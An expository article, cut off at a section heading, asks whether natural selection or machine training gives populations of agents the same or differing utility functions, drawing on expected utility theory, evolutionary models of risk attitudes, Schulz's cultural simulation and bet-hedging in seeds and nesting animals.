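# Whether Evolved and Trained Populations of Agents Have Diverse Utility Functions

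## What it means for agents to share a utility function

A utility function represents an agent's choices by assigning a number to each outcome, so that the agent picks the available option with the highest number. Biologists, economists and AI researchers use utility functions to describe populations of foraging animals, shoppers and language models, and many of their models give every member of a population the same function. Natural selection and machine training both shape the behaviour that the function represents. Whether either process tends to produce one common utility function or a range of different ones is an open question in several fields, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as "the same" function. Variation in utility functions is usually called preference heterogeneity, which means lasting differences between agents' utility functions rather than differences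 in their circumstances, beliefs or random error.

### Utility, risk and curvature

When an agent knows what each act will bring, a bare ranking of outcomes settles its choices. Under uncertainty it does not. Expected utility theory values an act $A$ by averaging the utilities of its possible outcomes $o$, with each outcome's probability given the act as its weight:

$$EU(A)=\sum_o P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

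The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose the walker assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry with an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 4. Another walker assigns the same outcomes 8, 4 and 2, so taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4. Both walkers rank the three outcomes in the same order, but the first takes the umbrella and the second leaves it. To share a utility function, agents must therefore agree on the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as on their order.

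Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves every choice unchanged. If an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, some utility function represents them, even if the agent never calculates anything. That function is unique up to this kind of rescaling, a theorem stated in a companion entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy on rivals to expected utility. Utility only measures how strongly the agent wants something and is not a further good that it pursues. Someone who pursues chocolate ice cream wants the ice cream, as LessWrong's entry *utility function* points out.

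The shape of a utility function is its functional form and curvature, which fix attitudes to risk, as distinct from which outcomes it ranks highest. If each extra unit of some resource $y$ adds less utility than the one before, the curve flattens as it rises, and the agent prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Much of the literature works with one family of curves, those with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

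$$u(y)=\frac{y^{1-\rho}-1}{1-\rho}\quad(\rho\neq 1),\qquad u(y)=\ln y\quad(\rho=1)$$

The CRRA coefficient $\rho$ alone sets risk aversion in this family. *Why wait?* (2026), a paper on the timing of decisions in biology, economics and machine learning, describes it as the percentage fall in marginal utility (the utility of a little more) for each one per cent rise in resources. When an agent's resources double, the value of one more unit stays the same at $\rho=0$, halves at $\rho=1$ and drops to a quarter at $\rho=2$. Agents with negative coefficients like risk.

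A convenient way to compare such agents is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an agent finds exactly as good as a given gamble. For CRRA utility it is

$$CE=\left(\mathbb{E}[y^{1-\rho}]\right)^{1/(1-\rho)}$$

with the geometric mean taking over at $\rho=1$. Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, use a gamble that pays 4 or 0.25 at even odds, and it separates three standard cases well.

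| CRRA coefficient | Utility of $y$ | Certainty equivalent of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk neutral) | $y-1$ | 2.125, the arithmetic mean |
| 1 (logarithmic) | $\ln y$ | 1, the geometric mean |
| 2 (harmonic) | $1-1/y$ | about 0.47, the harmonic mean |

If the sure amount is 1.5 instead, only the risk-neutral agent gambles. If it is 0.75, all but the harmonic agent gamble. The agents all prefer more to less and agree about the odds, so their choices differ only because their utility functions have different curvature.

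### Four claims that sound alike

The claim that agents have the same utility function can mean at least four things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

- The agents have the same function with the same parameters. Two agents with a CRRA coefficient of 1 both value the gamble at 1, and given the same beliefs and circumstances they agree about every other gamble as well.
- The agents have the same form with different parameters. The three agents in the table all belong to the CRRA family, though their valuations of one gamble run from 0.47 to 2.125.
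- The agents have different forms. A common alternative to CRRA is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), for instance $u(y)=-e^{-y}$. An agent with this function values the gamble at about 0.92, which is hard to tell from the logarithmic agent's 1. Multiply both prizes by ten and the logarithmic agent's valuation rises to 10, while the CARA agent's rises only to about 3.2.
- The agents have the same form at a different scale or intensity: one has $u$ and the other $3u$.

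The difference of scale is the slippery one. In plain expected utility theory it is no difference at all, since $u$ and $3u$ lead to identical choices. It does not follow that the agent with $3u$ cares three times as much, because each agent's numbers come from that agent's preferences alone and no preference spans the two. Scale acquires a meaning only when choice is noisy. In the logit model, a standard random utility model (one in which each option's utility has a fixed part and a random part), the probability of choosing $X$ over $Y$ is

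$$\frac{e^{\beta U(X)}}{e^{\beta U(X)}+e^{\beta U(Y)}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more consistent choice. Tripling $U$ has exactly the same effect as tripling $\beta$. If $X$ is better than $Y$ by one unit, an agent with $\beta=1$ chooses it about 73% of the time and an agent with $\beta=3$ about 95% of the time. One may say that the more consistent agent has more intense preferences or that it makes less noise, and the choices alone cannot settle which.

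### How agents with the same utilities come to behave differently

The most familiar reason that agents with the same utility function choose differently is that their circumstances differ. Daniel Bernoulli observed in 1738 that a rich man, but not a pauper, may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. This can be true even if both men have the same logarithmic utility over total wealth, because the gamble is then worth buying only for someone with more than 49,500 ducats. An observer who recorded their purchases but not their wealth would attribute the difference to temperament.

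Agents with the same utility function can also act differently because their beliefs differ. The walker who took the umbrella believed the chance of rain was 0.6. A second walker with the same utilities who believed it was 0.4 would leave the umbrella at home, because leaving it would have an expected utility of 6, compared with 5 for taking it.

Choices can also be random in two ways that are easy to confuse. In a random utility model, the value of an option fluctuates from moment to moment, so an agent can choose differently on different occasions without making a mistake. In a model of error, the agent's ranking of the options stays fixed, but the agent sometimes fails to choose the best one. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, assume error of this kind, in which the agent may choose the worse of two options when their utilities are very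 close. Under either model, two agents with the same utility function will produce different records of choice, and they will look like different types if the records are short.

Noise can also make the less risk-averse of two agents look more risk averse. Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, imagine an analyst who fits CRRA utilities with normally distributed noise to two people. Anne has a coefficient of 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.5, and Bob has 0.3 and 1. Offered a sure \$10 or an even chance of \$4 or \$16, Anne, who is more risk averse, takes the safe option 65% of the time and Bob 62%. If all the amounts are tripled, the fitted model predicts 69% for Anne and 74% for Bob. Tripling the stakes multiplies Anne's utility differences by $3^{0.2}$, about 1.25, and Bob's by $3^{0.7}$, about 2.16, but leaves the noise unchanged, so noise overrides Bob's milder preference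 for safety less often. Sung and Wincelberg prove that CRRA and CARA utilities generate such reversals for some pair of lotteries however the noise differs between the two people. How often someone chooses the safe option is therefore a poor measure of their risk aversion, and estimates based on one level of stakes deserve some suspicion.

### Stigler and Becker's proposal

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people, and explain any difference in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. To make this work, they assumed that a household gets utility from "commodities" it produces using its own time, its skill and the goods it buys, rather than from the goods themselves.

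In Stigler and Becker's account, a person who listens to more good music the more he has heard has the same utility function as before, even though his taste seems to have changed. He has accumulated a stock of "consumption capital", so each hour of listening yields more appreciation, and he consumes more of it. Heroin has the opposite effect. Euphoria today reduces the stock, so the same euphoria tomorrow takes more heroin. If the user's demand for euphoria falls little in response, he takes more of the drug while enjoying less of the effect.

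"De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" presents its proposal as a thesis that can't be proved directly and should be judged by how productive it is. It dismisses appeals to differing tastes as a "convenient crutch" for analysis that has stalled. This makes the proposal a rule for doing research rather than a finding about people. The paper works through addiction, habit, advertising and fashion. It doesn't address risk aversion, and it mentions time preference only to doubt its usefulness, although much of the later evidence on human differences concerns those two traits. The proposal is also hard to test. Nobody observes a stock of music capital directly, so an analyst who may assume whatever stock fits the data can redescribe any lasting difference in taste as a difference in capital. The proposal can be tested only where there is an independent measure of the stock, such as past hours of listening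 or years of training. Two people who match on those measures but still differ in taste would count against it.

### Goals that refer to the agent itself

Agents can want incompatible things even when they run the same program. Suppose two copies of an agent share an environment, and the program of each contains the goal "resources for me". Write $r(w,i)$ for the resources that agent $i$ holds in world $w$. Copy A ranks worlds by $r(w,A)$ and copy B by $r(w,B)$. A prefers a world in which it holds nine units and B holds one to a world with those holdings swapped, while B prefers the reverse. If the total is fixed, the two rankings are exact opposites. The program does not define a ranking of worlds until someone specifies which copy is running it, because the word "me" has no referent before then.

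A goal such as "as many trees as possible" doesn't refer to any agent, so two copies of an agent with that goal rank all possible worlds the same way. Agents with different goals can also rank worlds the same way, as when a merchant wants wealth for himself and his loyal steward wants wealth for the merchant.

Economists usually define utility over an agent's own consumption, so they would say that two copies of a resource-seeking agent have identical preferences. Anyone interested in conflict will define utility over states of the world and call the copies rivals, since each wants the resources for itself. Both usages are valid, but a claim that selection or training yields "the same utility function" means something different under each. Animals in a pack that all inherit a disposition to feed themselves have the same utility function in the economist's sense, but they will compete over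 a single carcass. Only a shared utility function over states of the world removes the grounds for conflict. The same distinction applies to copies of a language model working for different users.

### Fitness and reward are not utility

Selection favours whatever raises reproductive fitness, roughly the number of descendants, but that does not mean evolved agents all share fitness as their utility function. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that a utility for descendants alone would be best for an agent that fully understood the causal and statistical structure of its world. No real animal understands that much, and an agent with imperfect understanding does better if it also attaches some utility directly to acts such as eating and sex.

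In their model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as a risky chance to eat. Accepting leads to success (surviving to reproduce) with probability $p$, and rejecting does so with probability $q$. Success has a utility of 1, and the act of accepting has a separate utility $y$. The agent forms an estimate $\delta$ of the difference $p-q$ and accepts when $y+\delta>0$, whereas maximizing fitness requires accepting when $p-q>0$. If the estimates are perfect, the best value of $y$ is zero. If they were always 0.1 too low, $y=0.1$ would cancel the error exactly. The utility of an act thus reflects only the part of its fitness value that the agent's estimates miss, so two populations under the same selection for success could have different utilities for food because they misjudge different things.

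Individuals have too few offspring for learning from them to replace inherited preferences. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example in which option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B yields two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An individual who tries each option once and then commits to the one that did better, tossing a coin after a tie, settles on B a third of the time and averages 14/9 offspring from the committed choice. An individual with an inherited preference for A always chooses A and averages 5/3, so the preference spreads.

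Training reward is similarly distinct from utility. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust an agent's parameters, making some behaviours more likely and others less. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner, argues that trained agents will not in general come to value the reward signal itself, and that a reward function is not best thought of as a kind of utility function. An agent might, for example, earn reward for reaching a goal square that is the only red object in view throughout training. Agents disposed to reach that square, to reach red things or to seek reward would all score equally well. An investigator who fitted utilities to the choices of three such agents would find no difference until someone painted another square red or moved the reward. Turner's prediction about what agents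 come to value is empirical and could fail for particular systems. It is less secure for language models, which learn about the concept of reward from text before reinforcement learning starts. Even if the prediction fails, reward is still an input to training, whereas a fitted utility function summarizes what the trained agent chooses.

### What would count as evidence of preference heterogeneity

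To test whether differences in behaviour reflect different utility functions, an investigator has to give the agents the same options at the same known odds, and record or equalise their wealth, hunger and anything else that affects how much the options are worth to them. The investigator then has to repeat the measurement. If two agents differ the first time but not the second, the difference was probably noise. A difference that persists, and is large compared with each agent's own variation between occasions, is much harder to attribute to noise. It should also predict choices that were not used to fit the utility functions, at other stakes and in other settings.

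An even better test is to change people's circumstances deliberately. If Stigler and Becker are right, people should change their behaviour when their opportunities change, and people with the same opportunities should converge. Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, borrowed Stigler and Becker's title and framework for a field experiment that changed people's opportunities at random and measured their attitudes to risk, competitiveness and confidence. They found considerable differences between individuals at a given time. The design is more instructive than this result, because confidence is arguably a belief rather than a preference, and differences measured at one time include measurement error. Random assignment makes people's opportunities independent of their existing traits, which a survey of existing differences cannot do.

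Artificial agents are easier to study because an investigator can restore an agent to exactly the same state and give it the same choice a thousand times. Even then, a lasting difference between two agents' choices shows only that their utility functions differ somewhere. To tell whether they differ in a parameter or in form, the investigator needs choices for which the candidate forms predict clearly different behavior. A small gamble that a logarithmic agent values at 1 and a CARA agent values at 0.92 hardly distinguishes the two forms, but the same gamble at ten times the stakes does.

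## Why selection might give every agent the same utility function

### Selection towards a single peak

The simplest argument for uniformity is that preferences guide choices and choices affect reproduction, so selection should spread the preferences that lead to the most offspring. Even a small advantage is enough if it lasts. Suppose that offspring inherit their parent's utility function, and that agents with one particular function leave 2% more offspring than their rivals. The ratio of agents with this function to agents without it then grows by 2% each generation. If one individual in a thousand has the function at the start, half the population has it after about 350 generations and 99.9% after about 700.

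According to Robson and Samuelson, this reasoning requires that utility functions be heritable, that mutation produce a wide enough range of them, and that the fitness of each not depend on how common it is. Under these conditions, a simple process of natural selection keeps raising the population's expected fitness until the utility function with the highest expected fitness dominates.

The philosopher Armin Schulz, in *Intraspecific economics* (2025), illustrates the argument with the human liver before criticising it. If livers work best when they produce a certain enzyme at about 30 units per litre, and worse the further they are from that level, fitness has a single peak and selection will bring everyone's liver close to 30. How people evaluate the world matters at least as much to their survival as an enzyme level does, so one might expect their utility functions to have converged on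 a peak as well. People could still want different things, since a hungry person and a well-fed one should not pursue the same goals, but their utility functions would be built the same way.

A trait that selection has already optimized shows little inherited variation. The psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, give the example of leg number. Its heritability, the share of the variation between people that genetic differences account for, is zero, even though genes build legs. They infer that variation in a highly heritable trait has usually had little adaptive importance. If a particular degree of risk aversion had mattered greatly to our ancestors, people today should inherit only small differences in it. Twin and genomic studies can test this prediction.

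### Common ancestry and interbreeding

Members of a species may resemble one another even in traits that selection has not acted on, because they share ancestors and keep interbreeding. Schulz cites an estimate that human genetic diversity is about 0.1%. If a utility function depends on genes that have long circulated in one interbreeding population, separate versions have had little opportunity to form.

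This argument supports similarity between groups more strongly than similarity between individuals. Tooby and Cosmides report that 85% of human genetic variation lies within local groups, 8% between tribes or nations of the same "race", and only 7% between "races". Interbreeding has spread the variants across groups without removing them. A 0.1% difference in a genome of three billion letters is still about three million differences, so neighbours can easily differ in a trait that many genes each influence slightly.

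### Recombination and complex adaptations

Tooby and Cosmides's own argument is about complex traits. An organ, or a psychological mechanism with many interlocking parts, needs hundreds or thousands of genes that work together. Sexual reproduction passes on a random half of each parent's genes, so it keeps breaking up the parents' combinations.

A simplified calculation shows roughly how destructive this is. Suppose a population contains two designs for some mechanism, each needing its own versions of the same 50 genes, and 90% of the copies of every gene belong to design A. If each individual has one copy of each gene, drawn at random, the chance of a complete set for design A is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Nearly everyone has a mixture of parts that don't fit together. If design A's share rises to 99%, the chance of a complete set rises to about 61%, while complete sets for design B practically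 never occur. A gene for the more common design is much more likely to end up in a working set, so selection removes the rarer design.

The many coordinated differences between the sexes are only an apparent counterexample, because men and women both carry nearly all the genes for both designs. A single gene on the Y chromosome switches development onto one path or the other. In alligators, the temperature of the eggs determines sex instead. Tooby and Cosmides expect that if people have alternative behavioural strategies, a cue from the environment usually selects one of several programs that everybody carries, as temperature does in alligators. A genetic switch would commit an individual to a strategy at conception, before there was any sign of which strategy would succeed.

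Recombination does much less damage to simple differences. A variant that depends on one gene survives intact, and so does variation in a quantity that many genes each raise or lower a little. Tooby and Cosmides imagine that all humans have the same mechanism for aggression but inherit different thresholds for setting it off, so that some have a "shorter fuse". They also accept that a mixture of variants can be stable when a variant does better the rarer it is, and that the best threshold for anger is unlikely to be the same everywhere.

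A CRRA coefficient is a quantity of this kind. The recombination argument therefore gives some reason to expect people's utility functions to have the same form, but very little reason to expect them to have the same parameters. If everyone had CRRA utility, with coefficients ranging from 0 to 2, recombination would not disrupt anything. Tooby and Cosmides would regard most such variation as noise. In their account, parasites adapt to the most common proteins in their hosts, which favors hosts with rare ones, and the resulting chemical diversity happens to cause small psychological differences. That may be right, but a difference in risk aversion changes what people buy and which jobs they take whether or not it is an adaptation.

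A mechanism that everyone inherits can also produce different utility functions in different surroundings. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, considers an individual that can sense only whether an option lies above or below some threshold $c$, and that chooses at random when two options lie on the same side. If $F(c)$ is the proportion of options below the threshold, the probability of choosing the worse of two options is

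$$\tfrac12F(c)^2+\tfrac12\bigl(1-F(c)\bigr)^2$$

which is smallest when $F(c)=\tfrac12$. The best threshold is therefore the median of whatever the individual tends to encounter. In a valley where meals are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 units, it is 5, and in a richer valley where they range from 0 to 20, it is 10. Offered a meal worth 7 or a meal worth 3, an animal from the poor valley always takes the 7, while one from the rich valley tosses a coin. The two have inherited the same rule for setting utilities, and an observer would still fit different utility functions to their choices.

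### The attitude to risk that selection favours

Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, found that a uniform population's attitude to risk would depend on whether the risk is idiosyncratic or aggregate. Risk is idiosyncratic when chance determines each individual's outcome separately, as in a fall from a tree, and aggregate when everyone who takes the risk gets the same outcome, as in a drought.

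Let $R$ be the random number of offspring that an individual gets from some choice, and suppose that every member of a large lineage makes that choice. With idiosyncratic risk, good and bad luck average out within each generation. The lineage multiplies by $\mathbb{E}[R]$ every time, so after $T$ generations its size is

$$N_T=N_0\,(\mathbb{E}[R])^T$$

With aggregate risk, all members get the same draw $R_t$ in generation $t$, and the draws multiply:

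$$N_T=N_0R_1R_2\cdots R_T,\qquad \frac1T\ln\frac{N_T}{N_0}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln R_t\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb{E}[\ln R]$$

The last step applies the law of large numbers across generations instead of across individuals. The long-run growth rate, the factor by which a lineage multiplies per generation over many generations, is the arithmetic mean of $R$ for idiosyncratic risk and the geometric mean for aggregate risk. If all members of a lineage share one preference, the best one values offspring linearly in the first case and logarithmically in the second. A lineage that spreads its members over different choices can sometimes do better. Heller and Nehama trace this pairing of linear and logarithmic utility to both Lewontin and Cohen (1969) and Robson.

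Suppose the gamble that pays 4 or 0.25 at even odds pays in offspring, and the alternative is a sure 1.5 offspring. After 20 generations, a lineage that always takes the sure option has grown about 3,300-fold. If the gamble is idiosyncratic, a lineage that always gambles has grown about 3.5-million-fold. If the gamble is aggregate, and ten of the generations are good and ten bad, the gambling lineage is the same size as when it started.

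Most choices involve both kinds of risk, and most are about food or shelter rather than offspring directly. Robson's general criterion, as he restated it in 2001, covers both complications:

$$\sum_s \pi_s \ln\Bigl(\sum_k q_{k,s}\,\psi(x_{k,s})\Bigr)$$

Here $\pi_s$ is the probability of environment $s$, $q_{k,s}$ is an individual's chance of getting the bundle of goods $x_{k,s}$ in that environment, and $\psi(x)$ is the expected number of offspring from bundle $x$. The inner sum averages over individual luck, and the logarithm applies only across environments. If the expected number of offspring is the square root of food, $\psi(x)=\sqrt{x}$, the selected type acts as if its CRRA coefficient for food were 0.5 when the risk is idiosyncratic and 1 when it is aggregate. The certainty equivalent of a 50-50 gamble between 4 and 0.25 units of food is then about 1.56 units in the first case and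 1 unit in the second.

No ordinary expected-utility function over an individual's own outcomes can represent this, because the agent treats two gambles with identical odds and prizes differently. It may even choose the gamble with smaller prizes, since an idiosyncratic gamble on 3.9 or 0.24 offspring gives a growth rate of 2.07, while an aggregate gamble on 4 or 0.25 gives a growth rate of 1. An investigator who tested one person on idiosyncratic risks and another on aggregate risks could therefore mistake a common attitude for two different ones. *Evolved Preferences*, a short note by the economist Robin Hanson (1997), suggests that Robson's result might explain why people seem less concerned about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, plague or ecological collapse. Those dangers differ in many other ways, so the pattern is weak evidence.

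Robson's result also assumes that the function $\psi$ is the same for all types, and much of the uniformity comes from this assumption. If large and small animals, or males and females, turn food into offspring at different rates, the same criterion gives each of them a different utility function over food. The optimal utility function also depends on the form aggregate risk takes. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* models births and deaths in continuous time, and the evolutionarily optimal utility has one term for environmental changes that alter birth and death rates and another for disasters that suddenly reduce the population. The growth equation shows why the terms are separate. A fluctuating growth rate adds to the logarithm of population size, so only its average matters in the long run, whereas a disaster multiplies the population by some fraction, and it matters a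 great deal whether every member of the lineage is exposed at once.

### Whether long selection leads to valuing descendants

Hanson later took the case for uniformity much further in *On Evolved Values*, a 2021 essay on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that selection already favours creatures that act roughly as if they had accurate beliefs and valued having many descendants, at least in the environments where they evolved. Humans do this through a mess of habits and desires that they poorly understand. Hanson thinks a creature that knew it wanted more descendants would be better at working out how to get them in varied and changing environments. He therefore expects that, with enough further selection, our descendants, whether biological or artificial, will come to value having descendants directly and abstractly. He doesn't expect social control to prevent this, because if a government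 rationed reproduction, selection would favour those who were good at winning its approval as a means of reproducing.

Samuelson and Swinkels's result for an agent with perfect understanding supports part of this, but real agents' understanding may never be good enough. *Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* gives a reason for doubt: fitness plays out over a longer time than the decision-maker's life, so organisms need proxies that give feedback soon enough to learn from. Robson compares utility to the scores that the chess program Deep Blue gave to pieces and positions because it could not calculate to the end of the game. Hanson could reply that a creature that wanted descendants would still use proxies, but would hold them as beliefs about what works and drop them when circumstances changed. His prediction then depends on whether such reasoning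 outperforms inherited desires, and nobody has shown that it does in general.

Even if Hanson is right, the creatures he describes would disagree about how the world should go, because each would value its own descendants. They would be rivals, like two copies of an agent that wants resources for itself.

Hanson added that there may be many possible equilibria, in some of which maximizing reproduction also serves other values. He also said a civilization could avoid this outcome by halting evolution, though he thinks that would require giving up too much. In *More On Evolved Values*, he partly changed his mind. He now compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression on others. Agents declare values largely to show which coalitions they support, so different agents benefit from declaring different values. On this view, a survey of stated values would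 show diversity even if every member of the population ultimately wanted the same thing.

### The use of the argument to compare utilities between people

Philosophers and economists have applied the uniformity argument to the old problem of whether anyone can meaningfully compare one person's gain in utility with another's. A government needs such comparisons to know whether a policy helps the winners more than it hurts the losers. It cannot infer them from people's ordinary choices, because $u$ and $3u$ represent the same preferences.

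The philosopher Alvin Goldman addressed the problem in *Simulation and interpersonal utility* (1995). Rossi (2014), in *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered*, separates Goldman's claim that people compare utilities by simulation, imagining themselves in the other person's position, from his claim that simulation is reliable. Simulation is reliable only if people have similar minds. Otherwise I only find out how I would feel in your position, which may be nothing like how you feel. Goldman suggested that natural selection may have produced "a population of hyper-similar individuals", but granted that firm evidence would be hard to get.

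The economist Ken Binmore similarly argued in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (2009) that biological evolution might lead people to behave as though they had sympathetic preferences, which take account of how others fare by those others' own standards. Mothers care for their children, and humans extend some of that sympathy to spouses, friends and neighbours. Schulz thinks this argument assumes that people are alike enough for their sympathy to be accurate.

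The single-peak argument has particular trouble explaining why people would share a utility scale. Selection acts on what animals do, so if the scale makes no difference to behaviour, all scales are equally fit and only common ancestry could give people the same one. The argument is stronger if utility is a physical signal in the brain with upper and lower limits, and if agents make mistakes when two signals are close. Robson and Samuelson assume this, and in their model selection favours making the utility function as steep as the limits allow where decisions are most likely to fall. Scale would then affect behaviour, which would give some biological basis to a rule that economists have proposed on other grounds, setting each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1. But people whose brains had wider limits could still feel more at both ends.

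### Schulz's objections

Schulz first objects that people's evaluations may be broadly similar but still differ too much to be treated as equal. Most leaves on a sugar maple are about 4.5 inches across, but some are 3 and others 6, so one normal leaf can be twice as wide as another. If evaluations varied as much around a common average, someone who assumed they were equal could easily misjudge who gains more from a policy.

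Schulz's second objection is to the assumption that fitness has a single peak. If fitness has a plateau, where a range of utility functions do equally well, selection does not favor any of them over the others. If it has several peaks, a population may evolve toward whichever is nearest. Chance and the starting point then decide the outcome, and different parts of a population can end up with different utility functions. Schulz points to Tibetan highlanders, whose haemoglobin production differs from that of other human populations. The example shows that one species can contain more than one adaptive version of a trait. But highlanders live with less oxygen and may simply have a different peak, so it is not a clear case of several peaks in the same environment.

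Schulz's most developed objection is that people learn many of their wants from their culture. Selection may have given humans a system for acquiring preferences rather than one set of preferences. People would then share the learning system through common ancestry but could still acquire different preferences, much as nearly everyone inherits the capacity for language but people speak different languages. Schulz accepts that some desires, such as those for food, sex and shelter, are plausibly universal.

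### A simulation of utility scales that spread with farming

Schulz leaves open the possibility of comparison. He argues that culture may pull people within one society towards similar utility scales, even if the scales themselves have no effect. Stories, songs and rituals can suggest a baseline, such as whether to expect a life without pain, and a unit, such as how much discomfort is worth acting on. The same stories also teach practical lessons, and a scale can spread because people pass it on along with a lesson that works.

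His simulation makes this precise. Ten families settle an area. Each picks one of 100 farming practices at random, only one of which is optimal, and has a random utility scale between 1 and 100. The family whose farming happens to be closest to the optimum determines the society's founding myth, which includes both its practice and its scale. Families reproduce more successfully the closer their farming is to the optimum, and their utility scales have no effect on reproduction at all. Children inherit both traits with small random changes, which have a standard deviation of 1. As they grow up, they move towards the best current farming practice and towards the scale in the myth:

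$$s_{\text{new}}=s+d(1-b)(m-s)$$

In this equation, $s$ is the child's inherited scale, $m$ is the scale in the myth, $b$ measures attachment to what the child inherited, and $d$ measures how closely learning the scale follows learning to farm. Each generation, the farming advice in the myth moves a little closer to the optimum, but the scale in the myth stays fixed.

The spread of scales falls sharply. In one run the society ends up with scales between 70 and 80, and in another with scales between 25 and 35. Schulz also found that the spread stays small unless $d$ is very low.

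The equation explains most of this. Write $k$ for $d(1-b)$, the fraction of the distance to the myth that a child covers. Each generation adds random variation with a variance of 1 and then shrinks every deviation from the myth by a factor of $1-k$. If one ignores chance differences in who reproduces, the standard deviation settles at

$$\frac{1-k}{\sqrt{1-(1-k)^2}}$$

which is about 0.6 when $k=0.5$, about 2 when $k=0.1$ and about 7 when $k=0.01$. A weak pull is enough to keep scales close together because it acts on everyone in every generation. With no pull at all, random changes would go on accumulating, and only the chance extinction of family lines would hold them back.

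Scales therefore converge within a society because of two assumptions: there is one myth, and everyone moves towards the scale in it. Selection on farming keeps the society alive and picks the founding family, but it does not narrow the scales. Societies differ because each myth carries the random scale of whichever founders happened to farm well. The difference lasts because the myth's scale never changes and the societies never exchange people or stories. A society with two competing myths, or one whose young people learned from foreigners, could easily keep a wide range of scales.

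Schulz presents the model as idealized, and uses it to argue that comparisons of utility are sometimes possible and should be easier within a culture than across cultures. The argument most needs evidence for a step that comes before the equations, the claim that people learn from their culture how strongly to feel. A story about a man who tears his clothes in grief may teach listeners this, or only how strongly to show their feelings. Schulz grants that both are possible, but argues that since people evidently learn what to want, and not just how to act, they may also learn how intensely to want it. Misunderstandings between cultures can't show which is right, because they would occur even if cultures differed only in how people express feeling.

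## Why shared risk favours a spread of risk attitudes

Robson's logarithmic rule is best for aggregate risk only if all members of a lineage must have the same attitude to it. Agents with identical preferences all take a gamble or all refuse it, so a bad outcome hits all of them or none. If some gambled while others played safe, the lineage would give up part of its gains in good generations but lose far less in bad ones. Biologists call this mix bet-hedging. They first used the idea to explain why seeds lie dormant in the soil, and economists have since built on it to argue that evolution should make people differ in how much risk they accept.

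### Seeds, nests and coin-flipping

An annual plant's seeds can germinate in the coming season or stay dormant, though some dormant seeds die before the next season. *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (Cohen 1966) derives the fraction that should germinate for the lineage to grow as fast as possible in unpredictable conditions. Rees (1994) explains that a lineage whose seeds all germinate dies out in the first year when reproduction fails completely, while a lineage whose seeds never germinate dies out as they decay.

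Suppose a good year comes with probability $p$. A germinating seed yields $Y$ seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and a dormant seed survives the year with probability $s$. If a fraction $g$ of the seeds germinates, the lineage multiplies by $gY+(1-g)s$ in a good year and by $(1-g)s$ in a bad one. The average logarithm of these factors is highest at

$$g^*=\frac{pY-s}{Y-s}$$

as long as $pY$ exceeds $s$. With $p=0.7$, $s=0.8$ and a yield of 100, about 70% of the seeds should germinate. Rees reports the same rule from Cohen: when yields are large, the best fraction is close to the probability of a good year. With a yield of only 3, it falls to 59%.

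Hedging lowers a lineage's average growth. At a yield of 100, full germination would multiply the lineage by an average of 70 a year, against about 49 at the best fraction. But as the years pass, that higher average depends on increasingly rare runs of good years. *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment* (Lewontin and Cohen, 1969) showed that a population's expected size can grow without limit while its probability of extinction approaches one.

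Bet-hedging can be conservative, where every individual plays safe, or diversified, where one genotype produces individuals that do different things. According to *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, either counts as bet-hedging only if it gives up some average fitness to make fitness less variable. A population of logarithmic agents hedges conservatively when it turns down a shared gamble with a higher average than the safe option.

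Cooper and Kaplan (1982) argued in *Adaptive Coin-Flipping* that selection can favour random variation between individuals, as if each tossed a coin to decide what to do. Cooper (2013), in *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping*, later compared this to spreading money over several investments. Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, turned the idea into a general model of choice between two actions. Each agent takes action $a$ with probability $f$ and action $b$ otherwise, and its offspring inherit the same $f$. If the actions yield $x_a$ and $x_b$ offspring to everyone who takes them, the type that eventually dominates is the one whose $f$ maximises

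$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln\bigl(f x_a+(1-f)x_b\bigr)\bigr]$$

*An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) gives the example of animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. Each generation has a 75% chance of being sunny, in which case valley nests produce three offspring and plateau nests none. In a rainy generation the valley floods and the results are reversed. Brennan and Lo simulated five types that differed in how often they chose the valley, each starting with ten members. The first thirteen generations were sunny, and the type that always chose the valley grew to nearly 16 million, about 500 times as many as the type that chose it 75% of the time. The next generation was rainy, and the type that always chose the valley died out. By generation 25 the 75% type had 174 million members, and its nearest rival, which chose the valley 90% of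 the time, had 7 million.

All members of the winning type have the same disposition, and only chance determines whether each ends up in the valley or on the plateau. Brennan and Lo's model therefore explains how behaviour can vary among individuals with the same preferences.

### The best share of gamblers

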